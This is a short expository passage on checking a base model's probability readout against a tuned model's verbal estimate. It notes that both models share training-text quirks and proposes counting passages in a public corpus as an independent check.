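Agreement between the base-model readout and the tuned model's verbal estimate is mildly reassuring, because a badly chosen prompt or a missing wording would distort the readout but not the verbal estimate. It is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent measurements, since both models learned from similar text and could share its quirks. If both estimates are 75%, counting how often the view appears in even a few hundred relevant passages from a public corpus would be a better check than asking a third model.
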